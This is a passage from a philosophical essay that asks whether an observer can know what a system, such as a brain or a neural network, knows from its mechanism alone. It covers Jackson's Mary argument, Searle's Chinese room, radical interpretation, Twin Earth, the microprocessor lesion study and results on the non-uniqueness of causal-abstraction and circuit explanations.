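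The dispute over physicalism depends on the stronger argument, but an observer who wants to know what a system knows has to consider the weaker one. John has every fact about where John is, but he will still go looking for the Grand Canal. Even if Mary lacked only a skill, which is less than the weaker argument claims, that would matter to the observer. Robert Howell and others think the real target of Jackson's story is objectivism, the view that an objective description of the world can be complete. On their reading, every fact may be physical, yet people may be able to understand some facts only if they have had certain experiences. Owen Flanagan similarly distinguished the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the language of physical science can express everything, and thought that Mary's case may refute the second claim.

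### Would Mary learn anything?

Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland denied that Mary, a scientist with complete physical knowledge, would need to leave the room to find out what colours look like. Dennett argued that we cannot really conceive of knowing everything physical about colour vision, so we picture someone who knows a great deal and rightly judge that she would be surprised. In his version of the story, somebody tries to trick Mary with a blue banana, and she sees through it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she could do this by scanning her own brain and finding the processes that occur in other people when they see blue.

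This does not quite answer Jackson. If Mary has to look at the banana before she can say "so this is blue", looking gives her a new way of thinking about blue, which she then connects with everything she has read. As Gertler remarks, matching an experience to a brain scan counts as leaving the room for the purposes of the argument. Dennett would have to show that Mary could tell what blue looks like before looking. That is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that people can learn physics whatever their senses are like. Someone blind from birth could master the same textbooks and presumably still be unable to picture blue.

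Stoljar's more cautious doubt is that we are ignorant of many physical facts, so we can't say what someone who knew them all could deduce. Tom McClelland turned this into a dilemma for Jackson's defenders. If they have no reason to think that a finished science would leave out what red is like, we should not accept the argument. If they do have one, that reason would defeat physicalism by itself, and they wouldn't need the Mary story. The defenders answer that we don't need to list everything Mary knows, because we understand that it all concerns structures, causes and functions. This seems a fair reason to find the story plausible, but it doesn't prove that no amount of such knowledge could be enough to deduce what red is like.

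In a survey published by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner in 2022, 82% of respondents agreed with Jackson that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red, and the result held across a range of demographic groups. The survey shows that this judgement comes naturally to people, but not that it is right. The respondents were no better able than anyone else to imagine complete physical knowledge, and Dennett argues that this inability misleads us.

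Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision, was a real scientist in something like Mary's position. He did serious work on the subject although he was completely colour-blind. But he had an expert's knowledge rather than complete knowledge, so Dennett could accept that Nordby did not know what red looks like.

### Abilities

Lewis and Nemirow hold that knowing what an experience is like consists in having abilities. They can therefore agree that Mary gains something when she leaves the room but deny that what she gains is a fact. Gertler illustrates their view with baseball. A physicist can know every fact about how to hit a curve ball and still be unable to hit one. In the same way, Mary's lectures could give her every fact about seeing red without enabling her to remember, imagine or recognise the experience. Lewis argued for this view by elimination. The only alternative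 he saw was that experience gives people a special kind of information, which rules out possibilities that no lecture could. He rejected this alternative because he thought that physicalism has no room for such information and that abilities explain everything it was supposed to explain.

Janet Levin objected that seeing a new colour also teaches us facts, such as which other colours it resembles. Michael Tye replied that Lewis can allow this, as long as people could learn the same facts another way. They often can; Mary, for example, could read that orange lies between red and yellow.

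Earl Conee's objection is more serious. His character Martha is very good at visualising a shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen. Martha can now imagine cherry red, but she does not know what it looks like until she does so. Having the ability is therefore not sufficient for the knowledge. It does not seem necessary either, since a person with no visual imagination knows what green looks like while she is staring at something green. Gertler adds that if Mary can recognise an experience of red *because* she knows what it is like, her knowledge cannot consist in being able to recognise it.

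Martha's case also counts against Broad's claim that nobody could form the concept of a shade without having seen it. If someone like her is possible, an observer who has had similar experiences can sometimes form the concept of one they haven't had, through instruction and imagination. But we have no experiences similar to the bat's sonar to start from.

Stanley and Williamson also challenge the ability view, because they treat know-how as factual knowledge. If they are right, Mary's new abilities are new factual knowledge, which Lewis wanted to avoid. Yuri Cath answers that she may acquire a new state of knowledge without learning a new fact. In her room she could already know theoretically that a certain method is a way to imagine red, as she might know a description of a brain process. After her release she knows the same fact practically.

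Cath's answer keeps the ability view compatible with physicalism, but it gives up Lewis's claim that Mary gains no factual knowledge of any kind.

### Acquaintance

Conee thought that Mary lacks acquaintance with the quality of seeing red, which she can get only by having the experience. Before her release, she could know everything about this quality, including who experiences it and when. She would be like someone who knows all about a city but has never visited it.

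According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "acquaintance" may be ambiguous here. If it just means having an experience, Conee's view is only that Mary has a new experience when she leaves the room, which nobody denies. If it is a kind of knowledge, it may well include knowledge of facts. Mary can now reason that if seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*. Brian Loar used such sentences against the ability view because they seem to describe how things are.

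Churchland used acquaintance to argue that Jackson's argument, if it worked, would also refute dualism, the view that experience has non-physical properties. Suppose that Mary's lectures also cover everything non-physical. If no lecture can acquaint her with red, she will still gain something when she first sees it. Jackson replied in 1986 that a person could not know *all* the facts, physical and non-physical, without knowing what red is like. But this assumes that what red is like is one more fact a lecturer could include, which Churchland doubts. His objection makes it plausible that Mary lacks something because she learned by lecture, whatever the lectures were about.

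### An old fact under a new concept

Most physicalists say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Similarly, a person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. Loar held that Mary already knew about a certain brain property under its scientific description. When she sees blue, she gains a second concept of that property, which philosophers call a phenomenal concept and which lets her recognise the experience while she has it. She learns something when she uses it to think "so blue experiences are like this", even though she already knew that fact in her room.

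The comparison with Venus raises a problem, because the concepts "morning star" and "evening star" pick out the planet by two different properties, its visibility in the morning and its visibility in the evening. If Mary's two concepts work the same way, her new concept must pick out the brain state by some further property, presumably how it feels. The physicalist then has to explain that property too. Loar tried to avoid this by saying that the brain state triggers the concept directly, with no further property in between. Joseph Levine and others doubt that such a trigger explains how the feel of an experience is present to the person thinking about it.

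Derek Ball and, in later work, Tye argue that there are no phenomenal concepts of the kind Loar needs. People often think about things they barely understand by relying on others who use the same word. A patient can believe that he has arthritis without being able to say what arthritis is. Mary belongs to a community of people who see colours and talk about them, so she can borrow the concept of seeing red from them. Torin Alter replies that borrowing a concept differs from mastering it, and that Mary masters this one only when she sees red. He thereby concedes that Mary can think and talk about experiences of red before her release, though with incomplete understanding.

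### Having an experience and knowing whose it is

All these replies concern "knowing what it is like", and Martine Nida-Rümelin used a character called Marianna to show that people can confuse two things when they use that phrase. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Marianna starts in a black-and-white room like Mary's. She then sees red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but nothing whose colour she could identify from her reading, such as a banana or a picture of the sky. She looks at four slides, one red, one blue, one green and one yellow, and wonders which shows the colour that other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She might wrongly choose the red one, and she learns the answer only when she goes outside and sees the sky.

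Marianna experiences blue when she looks at the slides, but she does not learn from them that other people have this experience when they look at the sky. She needs to know this to attribute the experience correctly, and her physical knowledge could help. She could scan her own brain while looking at each slide and pick out the one that produces the activity the sky produces in other people. A friend could also just tell her which slide it is. Knowledge of the mechanism may never give an observer the experience, but once she has had it herself, that knowledge can help her work out who has it.

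The one doubt the scan would leave is whether other people's experiences match Marianna's. Philosophers have long imagined a person who is physically identical to you but experiences a ripe tomato as you experience an unripe one. If such a person is possible, matching brain activity does not guarantee matching experiences. Marianna would have to assume that the same brain activity comes with the same experience in her and in other people, as most of us do.

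### Jackson changes his mind

Jackson gave up the argument in the late 1990s. In 1982 he had defended the possibility that the qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. He compared pain and the behaviour that follows it to a scene in a Western in which John Wayne's head moves after Lee Marvin's fist. The fist on the screen does not push the head, because the film and the projector produce both images. But Mary is supposed to know about her new experience. If its quality has no effect on her brain, it does not cause her to say that red looks like this, and it is hard to see how she could know about it. Because of this problem, Jackson later concluded that something must be wrong with the argument.

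Jackson came to think that the feel of an experience comes entirely from representing the world in a certain way, and that physics can in principle account for this. When a man looks at a tomato, his experience represents something round and red in front of him. Mary can in principle find out what his experience represents without leaving her room, and so learn everything about what it is like. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson still took seriously the possibility that physical science tells us little about the intrinsic nature of the world, but he denied that this gives us any reason to think Mary learns something new about how things are.

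Alter, among others, doubts that a physical account can cover the special way in which experiences represent things. If Jackson's later view is right, an experience is a matter of what it represents, so Mary needs a way to establish what a brain state is about.

The table sets out what Mary lacks in her room on each view.

| View | What Mary lacks | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett, Churchland | Nothing that she could not work out | Reasoning from what she knows |
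| Lewis, Nemirow | Abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience | Seeing red |
| Conee | Acquaintance with the quality of the experience | Seeing red |
| Loar | A new concept for a fact she already knows | Seeing red |
| Jackson in 1982 | A fact about other people's experience | Seeing red, and knowing that others see it too |
| Jackson later | No fact about how things are | Working out what other people's experiences represent |

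### Experiences and plain facts

None of these views implies that Mary must be ignorant of the ordinary facts her subjects know. If she can tell from a man's brain that he knows a tomato is ripe, for example, she can conclude that it is ripe. The physiologists who study Fred could even sort the tomatoes as he does, using an instrument that separates the same two groups of wavelengths. They would then know which tomatoes belong together without knowing how the difference looks to him.

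It is less clear whether Mary can know facts about colours. If Broad was right that nobody can have the concept of red without having seen red, Mary does not fully understand the sentence "the tomato is red", and so cannot share the man's knowledge that it is true. Gilbert Harman similarly argued that Mary does not know everything about how colour vision functions, because she lacks the concept of what it is for an object to be red. But if people can borrow concepts from one another, as Ball and Tye think, she can know that tomatoes are red, much as Nordby presumably did. Even on Broad's view, she would miss only facts that a person needs the experience to understand. She could still know, for example, that the tomato is ripe or that it is on the table.

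Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that an observer like Mary would also lack one explanation of why people avoid pain. People tend to avoid it because of how it feels, and someone who has felt pain can give an explanation of their behaviour that differs from any physical one. If this is right, a scientist who had never been in pain could trace every signal from a burned hand to the muscles that pull it back and still not understand why people mind being burned. But she could say that the person knows the stove is hot.

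David Chalmers, one of the best-known defenders of the knowledge argument, does not extend it to beliefs in the same way. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers build tools to keep a running list of what an AI system believes and wants. He thinks it would be harder for such a tool to list conscious states as well, because the gap between physical or computational processes and consciousness is "much more pronounced" than the gap for states such as belief. If we define belief-like states by their physical and functional roles, there may be no gap at all. For perception, he suggests we might give the person reading the list the experience of redness, or settle for a mathematical specification of it.

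His contrast depends partly on how belief is defined. If a belief is just a state that plays a certain role in a system, someone who knows what role every state plays has what she needs to identify the system's beliefs. Some philosophers think that real belief also requires consciousness, and on their view knowing those roles would not be enough. Chalmers suggests that researchers can set this dispute aside by studying the functional states, which help predict what a system will do whether or not they count as beliefs in the full sense.

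Jackson also made Mary's task easier than a real observer's. He counted the functional role of each brain state and its relation to things in the world as physical information, and he assumed Mary was clever enough to fit all this together. She therefore knows that light from the sky acts on a person's eyes and nervous system and leads them to say "The sky is blue". Someone who had only a list of every cell and every current would first have to work out which of them had anything to do with the sky.

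## Would carrying out the computation by hand give a person the system's knowledge?

Polanyi's neurologist and Jackson's Mary study a brain from outside. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who does a system's work himself, following complete instructions one step at a time. Searle used the example to argue that a computer can't understand something just by running the right program. People still dispute that conclusion, but nearly everyone agrees that following the instructions doesn't teach the man what the system is supposed to know.

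### The man in the room

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader will say that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a store of ordinary information about restaurants.

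Searle then imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the characters in one batch with those in another by their shapes, and for choosing which characters to hand back. He does not know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the characters he hands back are the answers. If the rules were good enough, nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still would not understand them.

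The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes "strong AI" as Searle's name for, roughly, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

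Only the second step concerns the observer. The man in the room cannot share what the system knows, if it knows anything, and he cannot attribute knowledge to it either. To say that the system knows the customer left his hamburger, he would have to know that the characters are about a customer. Someone outside who reads Chinese can immediately tell what the answers mean, without ever having seen the rules. Unlike the beginner on a bicycle, who could not apply her rule fast enough, the man applies his rules without a mistake.

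Turing had described a similar person in 1948. He wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person following written instructions. The operator did not need to know how to play chess, or even that a string such as "N–QB7" was a chess move.

### What the two sides agree on

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle could not see how adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside the man. Searle concluded that the system would not understand Chinese, because the man still would not.

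*Block's Reply*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes Searle alongside the philosopher Ned Block, who defends the systems reply. Block points out that Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. He argues that memorising the rules does not remove the rest of the system, because the man now has to copy symbols from one imaginary sheet of paper to another. Block imagines doing this as a nine-to-five job. At work you respond to everybody as the program dictates, so if someone speaks to you in English, you ask them in Chinese to speak Chinese. At five o'clock you stop, and Chinese is meaningless to you again. Block thinks that two thinkers would share your body, and that you would be unaware of the other one's thoughts.

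Searle replied that the Chinese part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, while the English part knows that the stories are about hamburgers. He accused his opponents of assuming that the system understands, but he himself assumed that the Chinese part knows no more about the symbols than the man does, which Block denies. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the major replies for arguing about who or what in the room understands without defining understanding. That omission probably explains why the argument has lasted so long.

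Both sides nevertheless accept that the man does not learn Chinese. Block's story depends on this, because he uses your ignorance of what you are saying to distinguish you from the Chinese thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some critics who do not concede the point. Hauser argues that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. But he still could not tell anyone what the answers are about, so he would be no better as an observer. Tim Crane thinks that if the man had memorised the rules and also started living among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean. This is plausible, but he would be learning from how people use the words, which he could do without the rules.

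### Seven billion numbers and a pencil

Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper *Minds, Brains and Programs* in 1981 with their own reflections, in which they complained that he had hidden how much work it would take to carry out the program by hand. They said that working through a program of the time would take days or months of tedium, and that the rules for one that could pass as human would fill millions or even billions of pages and produce answers at the rate of "one per century (with luck)". In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett also objected to the phrase "bits of paper" and suggested imagining instead a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

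With a language model, we can work out how long the job would take. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per weight. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, therefore needs:

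2 × 7 billion = 14 billion operations per token

A person who did one operation a second and never slept would need about 440 years to do the 14 billion operations for a single token. An answer of a hundred tokens would take 44,000 years. The weights, printed 500 to a page, would fill 14 million pages. She would also have to be very careful, because one mistake per million operations would mean 14,000 mistakes per token.

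Dividing the work among many people would make it faster. In a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. If 1,400 people divided the work for one token and could pass on their results instantly, they would finish in just under four months. Eight billion people would need less than two seconds, which is a tolerable speed for a conversation. But each person would do only two sums, and would not learn from them what the conversation was about.

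### A calculator without limits

The stadium case does not quite settle whether speed is the obstacle, because nobody in it carries out the whole computation. The philosopher John Haugeland proposed a case in which one creature does. A woman's brain cells can no longer pass signals to one another, so a tiny demon inside her head does it for them. He moves between cells in trillionths of a second and stimulates each one exactly as its neighbour would have, and she goes on talking and behaving as before. Searle agreed that the woman understands what she says, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett also agreed, for different reasons. The demon works as fast as her brain did, and the system he operates knows things, but he need not understand her language.

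Philosophers who discuss speed mostly disagree about whether it matters to the system. Whichever side is right, running the room faster would not teach the man Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the comparison to show that Searle's room is too slow for us to recognise what it does as understanding. Dennett holds that a system too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness does not rule out thinking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than us would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

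If the person calculating also had unlimited memory, he could run a network on every possible input and remember every number. He would then know explicitly how the network responds to every input, which the owner of the file knows only implicitly. If the network writes Chinese, he would have memorized an enormous number of symbols without knowing what they mean. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Stevan Harnad's comparison with a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese.

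If the network writes in English, the man doing its calculations by hand can read everything it would say, unlike Searle's man, who could not read Chinese. The man doing the calculations still has to work out which of the output reflects something the network knows, because the correct calculation will produce a story in which Paris is the capital of Germany if someone asks for one. The billions of numbers he multiplied to get the word "Paris" may also mean as little to him as the Chinese characters meant to Searle's man.

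The man could also study the numbers he produces. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that people outside the room could ask in Chinese for the sum of 7,823 and 4,567, or of any other two numbers. No finite list could answer every such question, so the rules must include a procedure that amounts to addition. The man would carry it out without knowing that he was adding, like the visitor to the enlarged pocket calculator, who sees only switches. He might guess what the procedure was for if he noticed that a mark sometimes moves to the next column, but he would not learn this by doing the same steps a million times faster.

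The man in Searle's Chinese room can carry out the program, but he has not explained how it works. The thought experiment therefore shows less about mechanistic explanation than it may seem to.

### Using the system as an instrument

The person who carries out the computation by hand does learn its output. If the network writes English, he learns how it would answer a question. If he also has good reason to think that its answers to such questions are usually right, he can conclude that this one is true. We learn the temperature from a thermometer in the same way, without supposing that the thermometer knows it. Searle thought that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", but he could still have learned a sum from one.

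Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's sentences have no literal meaning because the model lacks the intentions that give words their meaning. They compare its output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like the English sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." There is no fact about whether the trail refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. But they accept that people acquire knowledge from language models. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the model's answer mentions bats, you naturally take it to be about the animal, since otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. They hold that this cannot be knowledge from testimony, because nobody has asserted anything, and they leave open what kind of knowledge it is.

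Treating the model as an instrument is one way to fill this gap. The reader interprets the words as ordinary English and relies on the fact that such answers, read this way, are usually true. This works whether or not the model means anything by the words or knows the answer, so learning something this way does not by itself show that the model knew it.

She does need evidence that it is reliable. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) mentions error, accuracy and hallucination metrics, which measure how often a model's outputs are false or unverifiable. These figures can mislead her if her question is unlike the ones in the test. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, getting 890 of the 900 easy ones right but only 60 of the 100 hard ones. If her question is hard, the model's answer has about a 60% chance of being right, although its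 overall score is 95%. It is also difficult to test a model on questions that nobody can answer yet, which may be the ones she cares about most.

A thermometer is easier to trust between the points where someone has checked it because we know that the liquid inside expands steadily as it warms. Understanding a network's mechanism might similarly give us reason to trust its answers to questions nobody has tested it on. But people can use a network without understanding its mechanism, just as most of us read thermometers without thinking about expansion.

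The answers also come without the evidence for them. Suppose a model with a good record on mushrooms correctly identifies one as poisonous. The person who asked now knows that it is poisonous, but not which of its features indicate this or whether cooking would make it safe. She can ask the model for reasons, but she then has to decide whether to trust that reply too. A lot of ordinary knowledge is like this. Most people know roughly how far away the Sun is because they read it somewhere, and they could not say how astronomers measured it.

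Calculating the answer by hand adds nothing to this kind of knowledge. Someone who types the same question into a computer gets the answer in a second or two, with the same evidence that it is right and without the 14,000 slips per token. Searle's man is worse off than either of them because he does not know what his answer says. He can be fairly sure that it is true if someone he trusts tells him that his answers are nearly always correct. Someone who reads Chinese could tell him what it says without seeing the rules.

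## Can the meaning of internal states be worked out from the mechanism alone?

Searle's man could learn what his characters mean by asking somebody who reads Chinese. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis posed a similar problem for an observer who has nobody to ask. She knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system that could help, and from this she must work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis put the task this way: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest."

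Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had limited the interpreter to Karl's behaviour. Lewis let her look inside Karl's head as well, and gave her some principles. For example, she should credit Karl with beliefs that are reasonable given the evidence he has met, and with desires that make sense of what he does. Lewis said that if someone proved that two different solutions could satisfy all of his principles perfectly, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles.

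Chalmers restates the problem for artificial systems. His interpreter starts from the computational facts about a network, including its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, but an observer with a copy of a network can actually try. She also needs a theory of which of these facts make a state mean one thing and not another. Philosophers have proposed many such theories, and Chalmers thinks we are nowhere near a complete one.

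### What could give a state its content

Some theories hold that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Certain neurons in the visual system fire when there is an edge at a particular angle in front of the eye, so on this view they represent such edges. Researchers reason the same way when they find that a unit in a network is active for pictures of cats and conclude that it represents cats. This approach works well for perception, but Chalmers notes that it works less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, presumably because democracy has no characteristic appearance.

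Information theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose the cat unit sometimes responds to a fox in poor light. Its activity then correlates with both cats and badly lit foxes, so on the simplest version of the theory it represents "cat or badly lit fox". The response to the fox therefore counts as correct, although we would like to say that the network has mistaken a fox for a cat.

Teleological theories look to a state's history and hold that it represents whatever it had the job of tracking while evolution or training was shaping it. If training kept adjusting a unit because this helped the network label cats, the unit's job is to respond to cats, and its response to a fox is an error. But training can leave the job unclear. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a unit that responds to grass helps the network label cows as much as a unit that responds to cows.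 If a unit trained on these pictures later responds to an empty meadow, we can't tell from the training whether it represents a cow wrongly or grass correctly. Oddly, these theories also imply that if somebody accidentally produced a file with exactly the same numbers as a trained network, only the trained network's states would mean anything, even though the two networks would behave identically.

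A state's content might instead depend on how the system uses it. For example, a state would stand for addition if the system uses it to get from 2 and 3 to 5, from 4 and 4 to 8, and so on. Such theories suit abstract concepts, and researchers rely on the same idea when they intervene on a system. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They found that activations about halfway through the computation mattered a great deal for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered the weights there, the model put the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. Although this looks like a changed belief, the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so it is hard to say exactly what the altered state was about.

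Chalmers says that use often leaves several interpretations open, and that philosophers increasingly combine it with information for this reason.

### One gate, two functions

Knowing how a system uses a state can leave the state's meaning open, even in a single electronic component. One example is a gate with two input wires and one output wire, whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. Engineers let the voltages stand for the digits 1 and 0, but nothing in the gate determines which voltage stands for which digit.

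| Input A | Input B | Output | Digits if high means 1 | Digits if high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A logic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high can be interpreted as computing either AND or OR. If high means 1, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The gate's physical behavior is the same under both interpretations. Adding more circuitry does not by itself settle which one is correct. If we swap the two digits throughout a whole computer, every AND becomes an OR and every OR becomes an AND, and the new interpretation is as consistent as the old one.

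Now suppose that the gate controls a factory press with two buttons. Each input is high while the operator holds down its button, and the press runs while the output is high. On the AND reading, the press runs exactly when the left and right buttons are both down. On the OR reading, it stands still exactly when the left or right button is up. These are two ways of stating the same rule, so once the voltages are about something, the choice of reading no longer matters.

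It matters that the gate's voltages represent whether buttons are pressed. The same gate could control an oven that heats only when the door is shut and the timer is running. A high voltage on the first wire would then mean that the door is shut, and nobody could discover this by studying the gate alone.

### The same insides in different surroundings

Hilary Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that what people mean by their words depends partly on their surroundings. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have been identical inside, apart from the water in their bodies. Yet when the man on Earth said "water" he was talking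 about H₂O, while his double was talking about XYZ.

Externalism is the view that content depends partly on surroundings. Some critics reply that the two men also share a kind of content, roughly "the clear liquid that we drink around here", which an observer could work out from their insides. Even if she can, "around here" refers to a different liquid on each planet. She would have to know which planet a man was on before she could say whether his belief was true, and so whether he knew anything.

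Putnam's Twin Earth story needs two physically identical speakers, one on a planet with H₂O and the other on a planet with XYZ. A language model fits the story better than a person does, because human bodies contain water and so would differ between the planets. If people on both planets had written exactly the same sentences, training on each planet's text could produce two identical model files. The word "water" in each model's output, if it refers to anything, would refer to a different liquid, and an observer who had only the file could not tell which.

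Putnam's argument shows that the mechanism alone is not enough to determine what a system's internal states mean. The missing facts are often easy to look up. An observer on the same planet as the system can find out where its training text came from, and Jackson and Chalmers both allow their observers facts of this kind. But these facts won't help her much until she knows which parts of the mechanism to connect with which things outside it.

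### A chip and three games

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Brown (2014) retells his answer in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, whereas a biologist would get a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each and observe the result, such as a peculiar buzzing noise.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as neuroscientists study a brain. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and built a simulation from the pictures. The simulation gives the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) at every moment. Jonas and Kording used it to start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall,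 and treated each game as a behaviour.

Neuroscientists learn a lot from injuries, so Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any one of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 transistors were necessary for just one game. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add digits, and are not specific to any game, so a researcher who concluded from these results that one was a Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong.

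Other standard methods had similar results. Jonas and Kording found single transistors whose switching closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they knew these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were a by-product of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which got some connections right but missed an obvious one. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they fall far short of what an engineering student learns about how a processor works.

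Jonas and Kording mention several standards of understanding, including the levels of analysis that they credit to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns how its physical parts carry out those steps. One diagnosis of what went wrong is that the experiments on the chip produced plenty of facts about implementation but no way to get from them to the algorithm. Jonas and Kording put more of the blame on the methods. They thought they would have learned more from damaging the chip if they could have made it repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

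Even with better methods, it would still be a problem to work out what an internal state represents. A processor can run different programs, so the same storage cell can hold the number of lives left in one game and the position of a monster in another. To find out which, the observer has to look at the program, and probably at the screen. Brains and trained networks are easier in this respect because what they have learned is in their own connections.

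### Testing an interpretation by swapping activations

Researchers who study networks often guess the algorithm first, as Jonas and Kording would have liked to do, and then look for it inside the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains what it takes for such a guess to be right. One of its examples is a small network that receives two pairs of digits and computes whether the digits match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results.

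Two units in the network receive the first pair. One is active when the first digit is larger and the other when the second digit is larger, so they have equal activations only when the digits match. We can therefore guess that equality between these units stands for "the first pair matches". To test the guess, we run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, for which the answer is yes, but give these two units the activations they would have for 1, 0, 0, 0. Under the algorithm, this mismatch in the first pair should change the answer to no, and it does. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. If every such swap has the effect that the algorithm implies, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

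This is a much stricter test than finding a transistor whose switching follows the brightness of the screen, but it still leaves some freedom in choosing the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm that checks the first pair and then computes the final answer in one step, so it has no variable for whether the second pair matches. Each algorithm translates exactly into the other, and the results of corresponding interventions always agree. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that such agreement does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

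### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The network had only two layers of three units each between its inputs and its output, so a computer could check every possible circuit.

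Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, by dividing each unit's activations into 0s and 1s so that the unit always behaved as some gate applied to the units that fed into it. The circuits had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Swaps of 0 and 1 did not count as different interpretations, so the AND/OR ambiguity does not explain these numbers.

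Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that matched them. The first algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both answers are yes. The second checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either answer is yes. Of the ways to match these algorithms to parts of the network, 159 passed the interchange test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

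As layer size increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had fewer units to spare for each gate. Nobody could make a complete count for a large language model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

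### Mappings that do the computing themselves

To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

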